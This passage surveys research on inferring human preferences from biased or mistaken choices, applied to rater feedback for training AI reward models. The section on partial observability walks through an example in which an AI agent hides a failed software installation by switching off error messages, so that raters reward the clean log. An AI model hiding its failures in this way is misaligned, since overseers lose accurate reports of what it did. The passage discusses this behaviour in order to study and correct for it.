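Suppose the time limit adds a bonus b to the longer answer, perhaps because hurried raters take length as a sign of quality. With β = 1, a hurried rater then chooses S with probability

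P(S over L) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(S) − r(L) − b))).

If the reference answer caused no distortion, r(S) − r(L) is still 0.85, and the time limit must have shifted the hurried choices by b = 2.23.

For S and L themselves, this is no better than deletion. The estimate is 0.85 either way, because the hurried choices only determine b. The benefit comes with pairs that raters compared only under the time limit, since deletion would leave the developer with no evidence about them. Suppose 40 of 100 hurried raters chose a short answer, M, over a longer one, N. At face value, r(M) − r(N) is ln(40/60), or −0.41. Adding back the bonus gives 1.83, which means that about 86% of unhurried raters would choose M.

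### What the correction takes for granted

The corrected figure depends on the bonus being the same for M and N as for S and L. It might not be if, for example, L is 200 words longer than S but N is only 50 words longer than M. Each assumption in the table fits all the data so far.

| Assumed effect of the time limit | Estimate of r(M) − r(N) |
|---|---|
| It distorts S and L but not M and N | −0.41 |
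| It adds 1.12 for every hundred extra words | 0.15 |
| It adds 2.23 to the longer answer | 1.83 |
| It adds 3.62 to the longer answer and halves β | 2.81 |

A wrong correction can be worse than no correction. If the true bonus for M and N is less than half of 2.23, subtracting 2.23 leaves the estimate further from the truth than the raw figure. Correcting also adds noise, since b is itself an estimate. With a hundred comparisons in each group, the standard error for M and N rises from 0.20 to 0.39.

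To choose between the assumptions, the developer needs more pairs that raters have compared in both contexts. If the time limit adds a fixed bonus and changes β, two such pairs with different rewards are enough to estimate both effects, and the developer can use a third to test the model. The developer still has to assume that the reference answer did not distort anything, because the same data would also fit a model in which it did.

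### A gambler and a fair coin

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argue that economists can often use a person's behaviour to infer both what they want and what mistakes they make. Their simplest example is someone who bets on a fair coin.

An economist picks a number r between 0 and 1. The gambler wins $1 with probability 1 − r if she backs tails and tails comes up, and with probability r if she backs heads and heads comes up. If she thinks tails has probability p, she does better by backing tails when p(1 − r) > (1 − p)r, which simplifies to p > r. The value of r at which she switches sides is therefore her estimate of the probability of tails.

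Suppose she switches at 0.5 when she has seen no flips, at 0.55 after six heads in a row, and at 0.45 after six tails. She believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is due after a run of heads.

The economist can now interpret her other choices. After six heads, she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the other way round. Since she thinks tails is more likely, she must like blueberries more.

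The same method can reveal her attitude to risk. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine two people, Fiona and Giles, who both value a sum of money at its square root, but only Fiona believes in the gambler's fallacy. After six heads, each chooses between these bets:

| Bet | Fiona's valuation | Giles's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 on heads, $144 on tails | 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 12 = 11.10 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11.00 |
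| $150 on heads, $100 on tails | 0.45 × 12.25 + 0.55 × 10 = 11.01 | 0.5 × 12.25 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.12 |

Fiona takes the first bet and Giles takes the second. An economist who assumed that both knew the odds would conclude that they differ in their taste for risk, or that Fiona is erratic. Once the economist accounts for what Fiona believed about the odds, her preferences are consistent and the same as Giles's.

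A model of the error can also show which choices a person would be better off facing. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), a gambler has seen a coin land heads three times. She turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, worth $105 on average, for one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, worth $102.50. With a new coin she would choose the first bet, and would still average $104.50 if it paid a dollar less on tails, so she is better off betting on the new coin for slightly less money. But if she could pick the coin, she might well pick the old one, because it pays more and she thinks she can predict it.

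This assumes that she values a dollar equally whether the coin lands heads or tails. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that a model with no mistakes could also explain her behaviour, if she enjoyed betting on tails after a run of heads. They call such preferences "wacky", and most people would agree. The assumption is less safe when people already have a stake in the outcome. An investor who would be poorer after a market crash may bet on one, even if she thinks it is unlikely, because she would need the money most then.

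Sometimes it is clear that someone has made a mistake but not which mistake it was. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who, before labour, predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic and would choose to do so, but who asks for anaesthetic during labour. Her prediction was wrong, but her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her only if she had underestimated the pain. If she knew how bad it would be but lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, her earlier choice is the better guide. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that would distinguish the two explanations.

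### Why wrong models survive

Bernheim calls the coin example a good case of inverting a model of choice, but doubts that economists understand most other decisions well enough to invert models of them. Economists have to consider more kinds of explanation than standard theory allows to account for puzzling choices, and then rule most of them out before they can infer preferences. Several models often fit the same choices, and Bernheim complains that economists rarely discard any of them ("theories are hard to kill").

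One reason is that everybody regards these models as approximations. When a prediction fails, supporters can say that something else also affected behaviour in that setting, or they can adjust the model. Bernheim's example is reference dependence, the theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to some reference point. Its supporters say it predicts a reported tendency of taxi drivers to aim for a certain income each day, but it does so only if the reference point is an amount of income and drivers judge each day separately. If the reference point were an amount of leisure, the theory would typically predict that drivers work more when pay is higher. Later research disputed the original finding, and the theory can fit either result.

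Models also tend to fail in new settings. Bernheim cites evidence that leading theories of fairness, which economists developed to explain bargaining between two people, failed to predict behaviour in games with three. A bonus estimated from S and L might fail for M and N in the same way.

He suggests that a model of error often amounts to a way of deciding which choices to trust. For example, an economist who treats impatience as a bias could use the choices that people commit to in advance, without the rest of the model. For S and L, the developer can likewise use the comparisons made with the reference answer. This doesn't work for M and N unless the developer collects new comparisons without the time limit.

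### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a program that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. It calculates the probability of many combinations of the three, given what the chooser did.

The choosers walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. Some don't know which places are open. Some discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward after a delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the chooser would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the chooser prefers to wait the extra day for the larger sum.

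Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. A model that allows only random error would have to treat part of her route as noise. The program instead infers that Alice likes the café somewhat better and failed to foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

In another example, a chooser goes to a donut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the chooser prefers the café. A version that doesn't allow for temptation infers that the chooser prefers donuts, because the chooser went to the donut shop more often.

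Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) thought the chooser preferred the café. The researchers take this as support for the program, but the split is hard to distinguish from chance. It is better evidence that people don't simply count visits. We also don't know that these people were right, and the researchers say that finding a better standard than human judgment should be a priority.

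The walks also have many possible explanations. When people didn't know what Alice knew, some suggested that she was unaware of a nearer donut shop, and others that she preferred the one she went to. The program also rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences as more likely than temptation. Its conclusions depend on which explanations the researchers included and how likely they considered each one beforehand.

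### When a known bias helps

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that a biased chooser can reveal more about what they want than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer knows the bias.

A perfectly rational rater who prefers S always chooses it, whether the reward difference is 1, 2 or 3. A rater who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 chooses S more often as the difference grows, so with enough choices an observer can use the rater's error rate to tell how strong the preference is.

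A systematic bias can also make comparisons more informative. Suppose r(S) − r(L) is 3. A hundred unhurried comparisons would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.47, because nearly everyone chooses S and the estimate depends mostly on the few who don't. If a time limit adds exactly 2.23 to L, only 68% choose S, and the standard error falls to about 0.21. The hurried comparisons are nearly five times as informative, but only if the developer knows the size of the bonus.

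Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in simulated choosers, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and random error. For seven of them, an observer could estimate the reward more accurately from choosers with some degree of the irrationality than from perfectly rational ones. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward function, so an observer learned almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the reward function.

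The observer in these tests knew exactly how the chooser went wrong. When the observer instead assumed the Boltzmann model for choosers with a systematic bias, the results could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Knowing the right kind of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to do much better than the Boltzmann model. Even assuming a slightly different form of short-sightedness from the real one helped.

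This is encouraging for the developer, who may be able to learn that hurried raters favour length but is unlikely to learn exactly how much. However, each simulated chooser had only one bias, and real raters may have several.

### How wrong a model can safely be

Any model of human choice is likely to be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters makes it true. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much error this causes in the inferred reward. They measure misspecification by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the assumed and true choice probabilities, which is zero when the two match.

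The first result is that when people choose from a continuous range, an almost perfect model of how they choose can still lead an observer to infer a badly wrong reward. Suppose people pick a number between 0 and 1, and their reward function favours either high or low numbers. Someone picks 0.8, so the observer concludes that they like high numbers. But people who like low numbers might be unusually likely to pick numbers in a tiny interval around 0.8. If the interval is narrow enough, this quirk barely changes the overall probabilities, so a model that omits it is nearly right but wrong about the choice the observer saw.

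Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because it requires a bias that targets the observed data. Their second result rules it out by assuming that the true and assumed choice probabilities are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising the reward of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more attractive again. Under this assumption,

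expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where c measures how sharply the logarithms of the probabilities curve as the parameters change. Improving the model then lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

The value of c can make a large difference. For two options in the Boltzmann model with β = 1, c is at most p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. Suppose raters choose S over L 70% of the time and the developer's model omits a bonus of 0.1. The divergence is about 0.001, and the estimated reward difference is off by 0.1. If raters chose S 95% of the time, the same divergence would mean an error of about 0.2, and at 99%, nearly 0.5. So a model that fits one-sided comparisons very closely can still be wrong about how strong the preference is.

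Hong and colleagues found the expected pattern in simulations of choosers who were short-sighted, misunderstood their environment or were still learning a task. They also had ten people play a spacecraft-landing game. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players. As they gradually shifted their assumed model of the player from near-perfect play toward this imitation, the error in the inferred reward fell.

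That test is favourable because the model moved directly toward the right answer. A developer choosing between a fixed bonus and a bonus per word doesn't know which one would move the model toward the right answer. Hong and colleagues also assume that the correct model would identify a single reward function, which sets aside the general problem that many combinations of preferences and errors explain the same behaviour.

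### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who reasons well may still give misleading feedback because they can't see everything the AI did. Lang and colleagues call this problem partial observability and study it in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

Suppose an AI agent tries to install some software, and the rater sees only a log of its messages. The installation may succeed, fail with an error message, or fail after the agent has switched error messages off. Let the rewards be 3 for success, 0 for a visible failure and −2 for a hidden one. The rater can't distinguish success from a hidden failure, because both leave a clean log. If they think a clean log means success 90% of the time, they value it at

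0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−2) = 2.5.

With β = 1, they prefer a clean log to an error message about 92% of the time. A developer who treats these choices as judgments of what the agent did will give hidden failures a reward of 2.5 instead of the correct −2, and training on that reward teaches the agent to hide its failures.

Deleting these comparisons would avoid this lesson, but it would leave no data if raters only ever see logs. A developer who knows what the raters believe can do better. If s is the reward for success and h the reward for a hidden failure, both relative to a visible failure, the comparisons imply that 0.9s + 0.1h = 2.5. This equation alone doesn't determine s or h. But suppose that on a harder task, raters think a clean log means success only half the time, and their choices imply that a clean log is worth 0.5. Then 0.5s + 0.5h = 0.5, and the two equations give s = 3 and h = −2.

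The developer needs to know how often the raters believed a clean log meant success, which may differ from how often it did. A small error about this belief can change the result a lot. Suppose raters on the second task thought a clean log meant success 80% of the time, and so valued it at 2. If the developer assumed 85%, the same calculation would give h = −6.5.

Raters can also be wrong about what an action will lead to. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) tries to separate people's goals from mistaken beliefs of this kind.

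### What raters think the AI can do

A rater who compares two short clips of an AI's behaviour may be thinking about what the AI will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car will drive perfectly prefers the short road. But if the trained car drives imperfectly, a preference for the cliff road may send it over the edge.

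One approach changes the Boltzmann model so that raters judge each action by how well they expect the AI to perform afterwards. In a simple version, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one leads to a second decision that earns 1 if the AI chooses well and −1 if it chooses badly. A rater who thinks the AI will choose well 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.8 and, with β = 1, prefers it about 69% of the time. If the AI will actually choose well only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2, and a rater with the same preferences who knew this would prefer it only 45% of the time.

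Dandekar and colleagues confirmed in a study with human participants that beliefs about an AI's abilities affect preferences. Priming participants to change those beliefs before they chose changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount. In separate simulations, training often gave worse results when raters assumed that the AI would act perfectly. The best results typically came when raters' beliefs were closest to what the AI could achieve after training on their feedback.

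These findings suggest that developers could tell raters, before they choose, what the AI can do, which is simpler than modelling each rater's beliefs. That is difficult if the developer doesn't know how capable the AI will be after training. A developer who already has the ratings can't inform the raters and would need to estimate what they believed.

### Choosers who are still learning

People's choices can also change because they are finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who sees a learner's choices but not the learner's rewards. It gives the example of a film recommendation system whose user tries several genres before discovering a love of thrillers.

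How much the observer can infer depends on how the learner learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the learner's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks toward zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by predicting that the learner's last choice is best. But no method can reliably recover the size of the rewards. Someone who gives up on comedies because thrillers are slightly better may make the same choices as someone who can't stand comedies.

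Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, from how often the user has made each choice so far. The proof assumes that the user follows the Boltzmann model with a known β and that the user's estimates of the rewards approach the true ones quickly enough.

Suppose thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies and β is 1, so a user who knows their own taste picks thrillers 73% of the time. If the user's first 20 choices are random, then after 200 choices the share of thrillers will be about 71%, which implies a difference of 0.89. After 2,000 choices the estimate will be 0.99. The early errors matter less as they become a smaller share of the data. The error from the hurried raters doesn't shrink this way if they keep making half of the comparisons.

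Deleting the first 20 choices would remove the error, but the observer would have to know when the user had finished learning. The result also depends on the user eventually learning what they like. Someone who dislikes the first comedy they see and never watches another may never correct their impression of comedies. Their later choices would be consistent, and an observer who trusted those choices would make the same mistake.

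### When to model and when to delete

Deleting the hurried comparisons is an extreme case of modelling the error, in which the developer allows the time limit to have a different and completely unknown effect on every pair. The developer can then learn nothing about the rewards from these comparisons. The more similar the effect is across pairs, the more the developer can learn from the hurried comparisons.

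Suppose the developer has measured the bonus on many other pairs and found an average of 2.23. For a new pair like S and L, a hundred comparisons with the reference answer give a standard error of about 0.22. If the bonus typically varies by only 0.2 from pair to pair, adding a hundred corrected hurried comparisons lowers the standard error to about 0.18. If the bonus varies by 1, the standard error barely changes, and the developer would lose little by deleting the hurried comparisons.

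Modelling the error is more valuable when deleting the unreliable choices would leave no data, as with M and N or with raters who only ever see logs. It is also worth considering when deletion would leave only an unusual group of raters. In both cases the developer needs an independent way to measure the error, such as a fair coin or pairs that raters have compared in both contexts. Without one, the correction may reflect little more than the developer's guess about what people want.

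Deleting the comparisons of S and L is safer than guessing at a bonus, since the reference-answer comparisons are enough by themselves. For M and N, no other data is available, but the developer can check whether the plausible models agree. Models with a fixed bonus and with a bonus per word both rank M higher, but if the time limit had no effect on this pair, N could be better by 0.41. Lazzati and Metelli suggest calculating the worst possible loss and collecting more feedback if it is too large. Always giving M would lose at most 0.41, while always giving N could lose 1.83. Whether 0.41 is acceptable depends on what the answers are for, and collecting a few dozen unhurried comparisons of M and N may take less effort than arguing about which model to use.

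## When the options the chooser considered are unknown

Every estimate of r(S) − r(L) rests on the assumption that the raters were choosing between S and L. A developer who shows raters two answers on a screen can be fairly sure of this. In other settings, an observer often sees what someone chose but not what they turned down, and a choice is evidence of preference only relative to the rejected options. For example, a diner who orders soup from a long menu reveals more about their preferences than one who orders it because nothing else is available.

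### A packet of peanuts

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a supermarket that sells two packets of peanuts. One has flashy packaging, while the other looks dull but costs less and contains more. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot assumes that she saw both and concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

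Suppose the robot initially thinks the shopper is equally likely to value the flashy packet at 1 and the plain one at 0, or the reverse. With β = 2, a shopper who sees both packets buys the one she prefers with probability exp(2)/(exp(2) + 1), or about 0.88. The robot's conclusion about her preference depends on which packets it thinks she saw.

| What the robot thinks she saw | Chance of buying flashy if she prefers flashy | Chance of buying flashy if she prefers plain | Resulting belief that she prefers flashy |
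|---|---|---|---|
| Both packets | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Only the flashy packet | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both with probability 0.6, otherwise only the flashy one | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

If she saw only one packet, she would have bought it whatever she preferred, so the robot learns nothing about her preferences. If the robot is unsure what she saw, it learns something, but less than if it knew she had seen other packets too.

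Watching her for longer may not help. Suppose she buys the flashy packet on ten trips in a row. If she has an independent 0.6 chance of seeing both packets on each trip, the robot's belief that she prefers the flashy one rises above 0.99. But if she either always sees both or never does, the belief after ten trips is only 0.59, lower than after one. A shopper who saw both every time would probably have bought the plain packet at least once, even if she liked it less, so ten flashy packets in a row suggest that she never saw the plain one.

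### Which errors do the most harm

Freedman and colleagues use the term "choice set misspecification" for a robot's error about which options the chooser considered. They classify such errors by how the assumed set overlaps with the actual one, and by whether the chooser had access to the best option in either set. They leave out cases where the chooser picks something outside the assumed set, because the robot would then detect the error and could fall back on a safe policy.

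They tested each kind of error in four simulated grids, where a robot travels from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner and some squares contain lava. The robot knows what reaching the goal is worth, but not how the person values lava or each extra step. A simulated person demonstrates the best route in their choice set. The robot infers the reward from this route, using the Boltzmann model and the choice set it assumes the person had, then plans its own route.

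Regret here is the true reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the correct choice set. It can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to push the robot toward the truth. The researchers drew six random pairs of sets on each grid for each kind of error, giving 24 cases per row. In the table, a "larger" set contains everything in the actual set and more, while sets that "partly overlap" each contain something the other lacks.

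| Assumed set, compared with the actual set | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlaps | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlaps | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so errors often made no difference to how well the robot did.

When the person had the best option, the errors cancelled out on average. The simulated person always demonstrates the best route available, so if the actual and assumed sets both contain that route, the robot sees the same demonstration whichever set is the actual one. Swapping the two sets then reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either set and each set in a pair is equally likely to be the actual one.

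The second condition may well not hold outside a simulation. A robot that works from a shop's stock list will often assume the chooser considered too many options and rarely too few, so its errors will mostly not cancel out.

If the chooser saw the best option, the robot does little harm by assuming she considered more options than she did. It wrongly treats the options she never noticed as rejected, but she would have rejected them anyway.

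### How a choice can point the wrong way

The worst results came when the person lacked the best option and the robot's set left out some of the person's actual options. In one example, a person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set left out the other bad route but included shorter routes with less lava. The chosen route was the worst in this set, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long journeys through lava.

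The same thing can happen with peanuts. Suppose a shop sells bags of 100, 200, 300 and 400 grams at the same price. A shopper values each extra 100 grams at 1, sees only the two smallest bags, and takes the 200-gram one. The robot starts with even odds on whether she values each extra 100 grams at 1 or at −1. With β = 2, its belief that she wants more peanuts becomes:

| Bags the robot thinks she saw | Belief that she wants more peanuts |
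|---|---|
| 100 and 200 grams (correct) | 0.88 |
| 200, 300 and 400 grams | 0.02 |
| All four | 0.12 |
| Equally likely to be the first two or all four | 0.79 |

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set when in doubt. If the set includes everything the chooser saw, it will normally include something worse than what they took, so their choice won't look like the worst option. In the table, adding the 100-gram bag to the robot's set raises its belief from 0.02 to 0.12.

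But 0.12 is still badly wrong, and the robot in the supermarket went wrong by assuming a set that was too large. Freedman and colleagues found the same problem in a fifth grid, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, which gave a regret of 0.67. Assuming a large set guards against the worst errors, but the last row of the table suggests that staying uncertain about what the chooser saw is better if the robot has some idea of the likely sets.

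The size of these effects may not carry over to other settings. The average regret of 2.06 has a standard error of about 1.3, and half of the total regret comes from a single case with a regret of 24.7. Freedman and colleagues also acknowledge that drawing choice sets at random is unrealistic. The reversal is more general, because it follows from the Boltzmann model whenever a choice looks like the worst one available.

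### What changes when an option disappears

Economists have studied the same problem in shoppers, and call the options that someone actually considers their consideration set. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out in *Revealed Attention* that we cannot infer anything about preferences from choices without some assumption about attention, because a choice of x could always be explained by the chooser overlooking everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner similarly fits any behaviour and any preference.

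Their own assumption is that removing an option the chooser hadn't noticed doesn't change which options the chooser notices. For example, a shopper who overlooked a laptop would notice the same other laptops if it sold out. The assumption fits people who look only at the first page of search results, and people who decide sensibly which options are worth inspecting.

Suppose someone chooses x from x, y and z, but chooses z when y is removed. If they had overlooked y, removing it would not have changed their choice. They must therefore have noticed y and chosen x anyway, so they prefer x to y. How they rank z remains unknown, because they may have overlooked z the first time or x the second time.

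Here this reversal reveals the preference, although ordinary revealed preference theory counts it as an inconsistency. Choices that fit a single ranking perfectly reveal no preferences under this assumption, because the chooser may have noticed only the options they took.

Masatlioglu and colleagues use the method to criticise Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation. In their example, a supermarket customer prefers t to x, x to z, and z to y, but visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. The shop always puts y and z in that aisle when it has them, never puts x in the same aisle as y, and adds t only if there is still room.

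| Products in stock | In the first aisle | The customer takes |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |
| x, y | y | y |

The customer never takes x when y is in stock, so the unambiguous choice relation wrongly ranks y above x. The new method recovers the true ranking from two changes in the customer's choice. Removing y changes the choice from z to x, so the customer prefers z to y. Removing z then changes the choice from x to t, so the customer prefers x to z, and therefore x to y.

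An analyst with evidence that the customer never visits the second aisle could first delete the misleading choices. This would leave x and y unranked, as with Rubinstein and Salant's four options. The shop could then put x and y side by side to learn the right ranking from the customer's choice.

The assumption about attention can also fail. On a crowded shelf, removing a jar that the shopper hadn't noticed may bring another jar into view. If she then changes her choice, an analyst would wrongly conclude that she had seen the first jar and rejected it.

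### Options that people notice by chance

Real shoppers don't always make the same choice from the same shelf. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume that the chooser notices each option x with a fixed probability γ(x), whatever else is on offer, and takes the best of the options they notice. If they notice nothing, they take nothing. This gives

P(x from X) = γ(x) × the product of (1 − γ(z)) over every z in X that is better than x.

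Suppose a shopper prefers the plain packet of peanuts but notices it only 30% of the time, while she notices the flashy one 90% of the time.

| On offer | Takes plain | Takes flashy | Takes neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both packets | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| Plain only | 30% | – | 70% |
| Flashy only | – | 90% | 10% |

In this model, an option's share depends only on itself and on better options. Removing the plain packet makes her buy the flashy one more often, so the plain packet must be the better one, even though she buys the flashy one about twice as often in the first row. Removing the flashy packet has no effect on how often she buys the plain one, as the model predicts. The rows with a single packet also show how often she notices each.

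Manzini and Mariotti prove that how often the chooser picks each option from every possible menu determines both the chooser's ranking and the probability of noticing each option. These data can also distinguish their model from the Boltzmann model, in which removing any option makes the chooser more likely to take each of the others.

The result depends on the shopper being able to buy neither packet. If she always had to buy one, removing either packet would raise the other's share to 100%.

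It also depends on neither packet affecting whether she notices the other. Suppose the flashy packet distracts her from the plain one, which she notices 60% of the time when it is alone. Each packet's share would then rise when the other was removed. The model rules this out, so an analyst would at least know that it was wrong. But Manzini and Mariotti show that if attention can depend on the menu in any way, the model fits every possible set of data.

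### Price changes that attract attention

Shops rarely remove products for research, but prices change often. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses price changes to study which options people consider. In standard models in which people consider every option, a one-dollar increase in the price of insurance plan A brings plan B as many new customers as A would gain if B's price rose by a dollar. A difference between these two responses suggests that the price change affected which plans people considered.

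Suppose A is the plan that people keep if they do nothing. Only 40% of customers pay attention, and half of these choose B, so B has 20% of the market. Raising the price of B by a dollar moves 2% of the attentive customers to A, which is 0.8% of all customers. Raising the price of A by a dollar moves the same number to B, but it also makes another 1% of all customers pay attention, and half of them choose B, so B gains 1.3% of all customers in total.

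An economist who sees only these market shares can work backwards. The difference between the two responses, divided by B's share, gives the relative increase in attention:

(1.3% − 0.8%)/20% = 2.5%.

This matches the rise from 40% to 41%. To learn that the starting level was 40%, the economist needs another assumption, for example that everyone pays attention once A becomes expensive enough.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a related version of the method, in which people may notice some products and not others. In their experiment, 149 Yale students each made 50 choices among random selections from ten products, at random prices. The researchers made expensive products more likely to appear on the screen. They knew which products had appeared for each choice, but tried to recover the students' preferences without using that information.

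A standard model, fitted as if the students had seen all ten products, estimated the effect of price at −0.05, less than a third of the −0.17 obtained from the true choice sets. Expensive products appeared more often, so students chose them more often, and the model underestimated how much high prices put them off. The new method gave −0.16 or −0.20, depending on how the researchers fitted it. It also estimated fairly accurately how price affected a product's chance of appearing, but its estimates of how much students liked the rarely shown products were much less precise.

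This is good evidence that the method works on real preferences when its assumptions about attention are correct. It doesn't show that those assumptions are correct outside the laboratory, because the researchers programmed the screen to follow them. The method also assumes that people care equally about a dollar whichever product they spend it on, and that whatever else makes people notice a product is unrelated to how much they like it. If price had no effect on whether a shopper noticed the plain packet of peanuts, her responses to price would be symmetric, and researchers could learn nothing about her attention from them.

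The distinction between preference and inattention matters for policy. In Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance programme for older people, over 90% of returning members keep the same plan each year. If they had considered the alternatives and found switching too troublesome, moving them to a cheaper plan with a right to opt out would achieve nothing, because they would switch back. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate that many aren't paying attention. Moving everyone to a cheaper plan would still bring almost no benefit on average, because people have to get used to a new plan, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

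### Assuming only a minimum number of options

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) assumes only that each person considers at least a certain number of options, without any theory of what attracts attention. If someone considers at least three of five options, they can have missed at most two better ones, so their choice must be among their top three. This usually narrows preferences to a range instead of a single estimate.

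They applied this to 111,890 American households that chose a car insurance deductible, the part of a claim that the customer pays. The options were $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000. On average, taking $500 instead of $250 saved $65 a year, and the chance of a claim was about 9%, so the extra risk cost about $22 a year. A household that chose $250 might be very averse to risk, or it might never have considered $500.

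Barseghyan and colleagues found that low levels of risk aversion could explain the data if households considered at least three deductibles but not necessarily all five. To explain their choices, more than three in four households must have considered fewer than all five. These results rely on a standard theory of how people weigh risks, so under a different theory, preferences might explain more of the behaviour and inattention less.

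The method can't help if everyone might have considered only one option. But we can still learn something if we know a limit on how many people did so. Suppose 70 of 100 shoppers buy the flashy packet of peanuts rather than the plain one, and at most 10 saw only one of the two packets. If those who saw both bought the one they preferred, between 60 and 80 shoppers prefer the flashy packet. If as many as 40 saw only one packet, the range widens to between 30 and 100.

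People can also notice an option but overlook something about it. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, found in an experiment that participants reacted much more to some features of the options than to others. Telling them the value of a desirable feature made them pay much more attention to it, even though they already knew the value. An economist who inferred preferences from these reactions could be substantially wrong. The hurried raters may have had a similar problem if they read L but missed the error.

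### What counts as an option

All of these methods start from a list of options, and someone has to decide what goes on it. Bernheim and Rangel's test for this, as with the red car, is whether a condition would stay the same if someone else made the choice.

Bernheim applies this to Norman, who has to order lunch a week before a meeting. Suppose he orders a salad if asked at 1 p.m., when he has just eaten, and a sandwich if asked at 4 p.m., when he is hungry. If the options are a salad and a sandwich, his choices conflict and the time of ordering is context. But one could also say that he cares about when he orders, so that "a sandwich ordered at four" and "a sandwich ordered at one" are different options. His choices would then be consistent.

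Preferences that depend on the conditions of choosing would also be useless to anyone choosing for Norman. An assistant who orders his lunch can't give him "a sandwich that Norman ordered at four", so Norman's choices don't show which lunch the assistant should pick. Bernheim therefore recommends assuming that people care about the conditions of choosing only as far as these affect what they get. The assistant can then learn from both of Norman's choices, although they conflict.

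Bernheim and Rangel count hunger as part of the outcome when it affects how someone experiences what they get, as Norman's hunger at the meeting would. His hunger a week earlier affects only what he orders, so it belongs to the context.

Sometimes people do care about the conditions of choosing. A guest who is offered the cake first may take the smaller slice out of politeness, but be delighted if the host hands them the larger one. A host who copied the guest's choice would wrongly give them the smaller slice. Bernheim suggests asking people whether they care about a condition, which is easier than measuring how much they care. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may still disagree about which conditions matter to people, but argue that their framework at least shows where those analysts disagree.

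A developer can apply the same test to ratings by imagining that the developer, not the rater, picks the answer a user will read. The answer's length, formatting and errors would stay the same, so they belong to the option. The rater's time limit and the answer's position on the left or right of the screen would disappear, so they belong to the context.

### The options a rater doesn't have

Comparing two answers avoids much of the peanut problem because, as Freedman and colleagues note, the choice set is the pair. The problem is more serious when people write example answers for training, because the developer sees one answer and has to guess what else the writer could have written. If an answer is short, the writer may have preferred brevity or may have had only five minutes.

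But a pair may leave out the response the rater would most like to give. Suppose a hundred raters compare S and L, and 60 of them think the two are equally good. The other 40 prefer S by 30 to 10. If there is no button for a tie and the 60 click on the longer answer, L, out of habit, L wins by 70 to 30. With β = 1, the estimated reward for S is then 0.85 lower than for L, although most of the raters with a preference favoured S.

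If raters had a button for ties, the developer would see 30 votes for S, 10 for L and 60 ties. Dropping the ties gives an estimate of 1.10, which describes only the raters with a preference. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer gives 0.41, which describes the whole group better. Both estimates now have the right sign.

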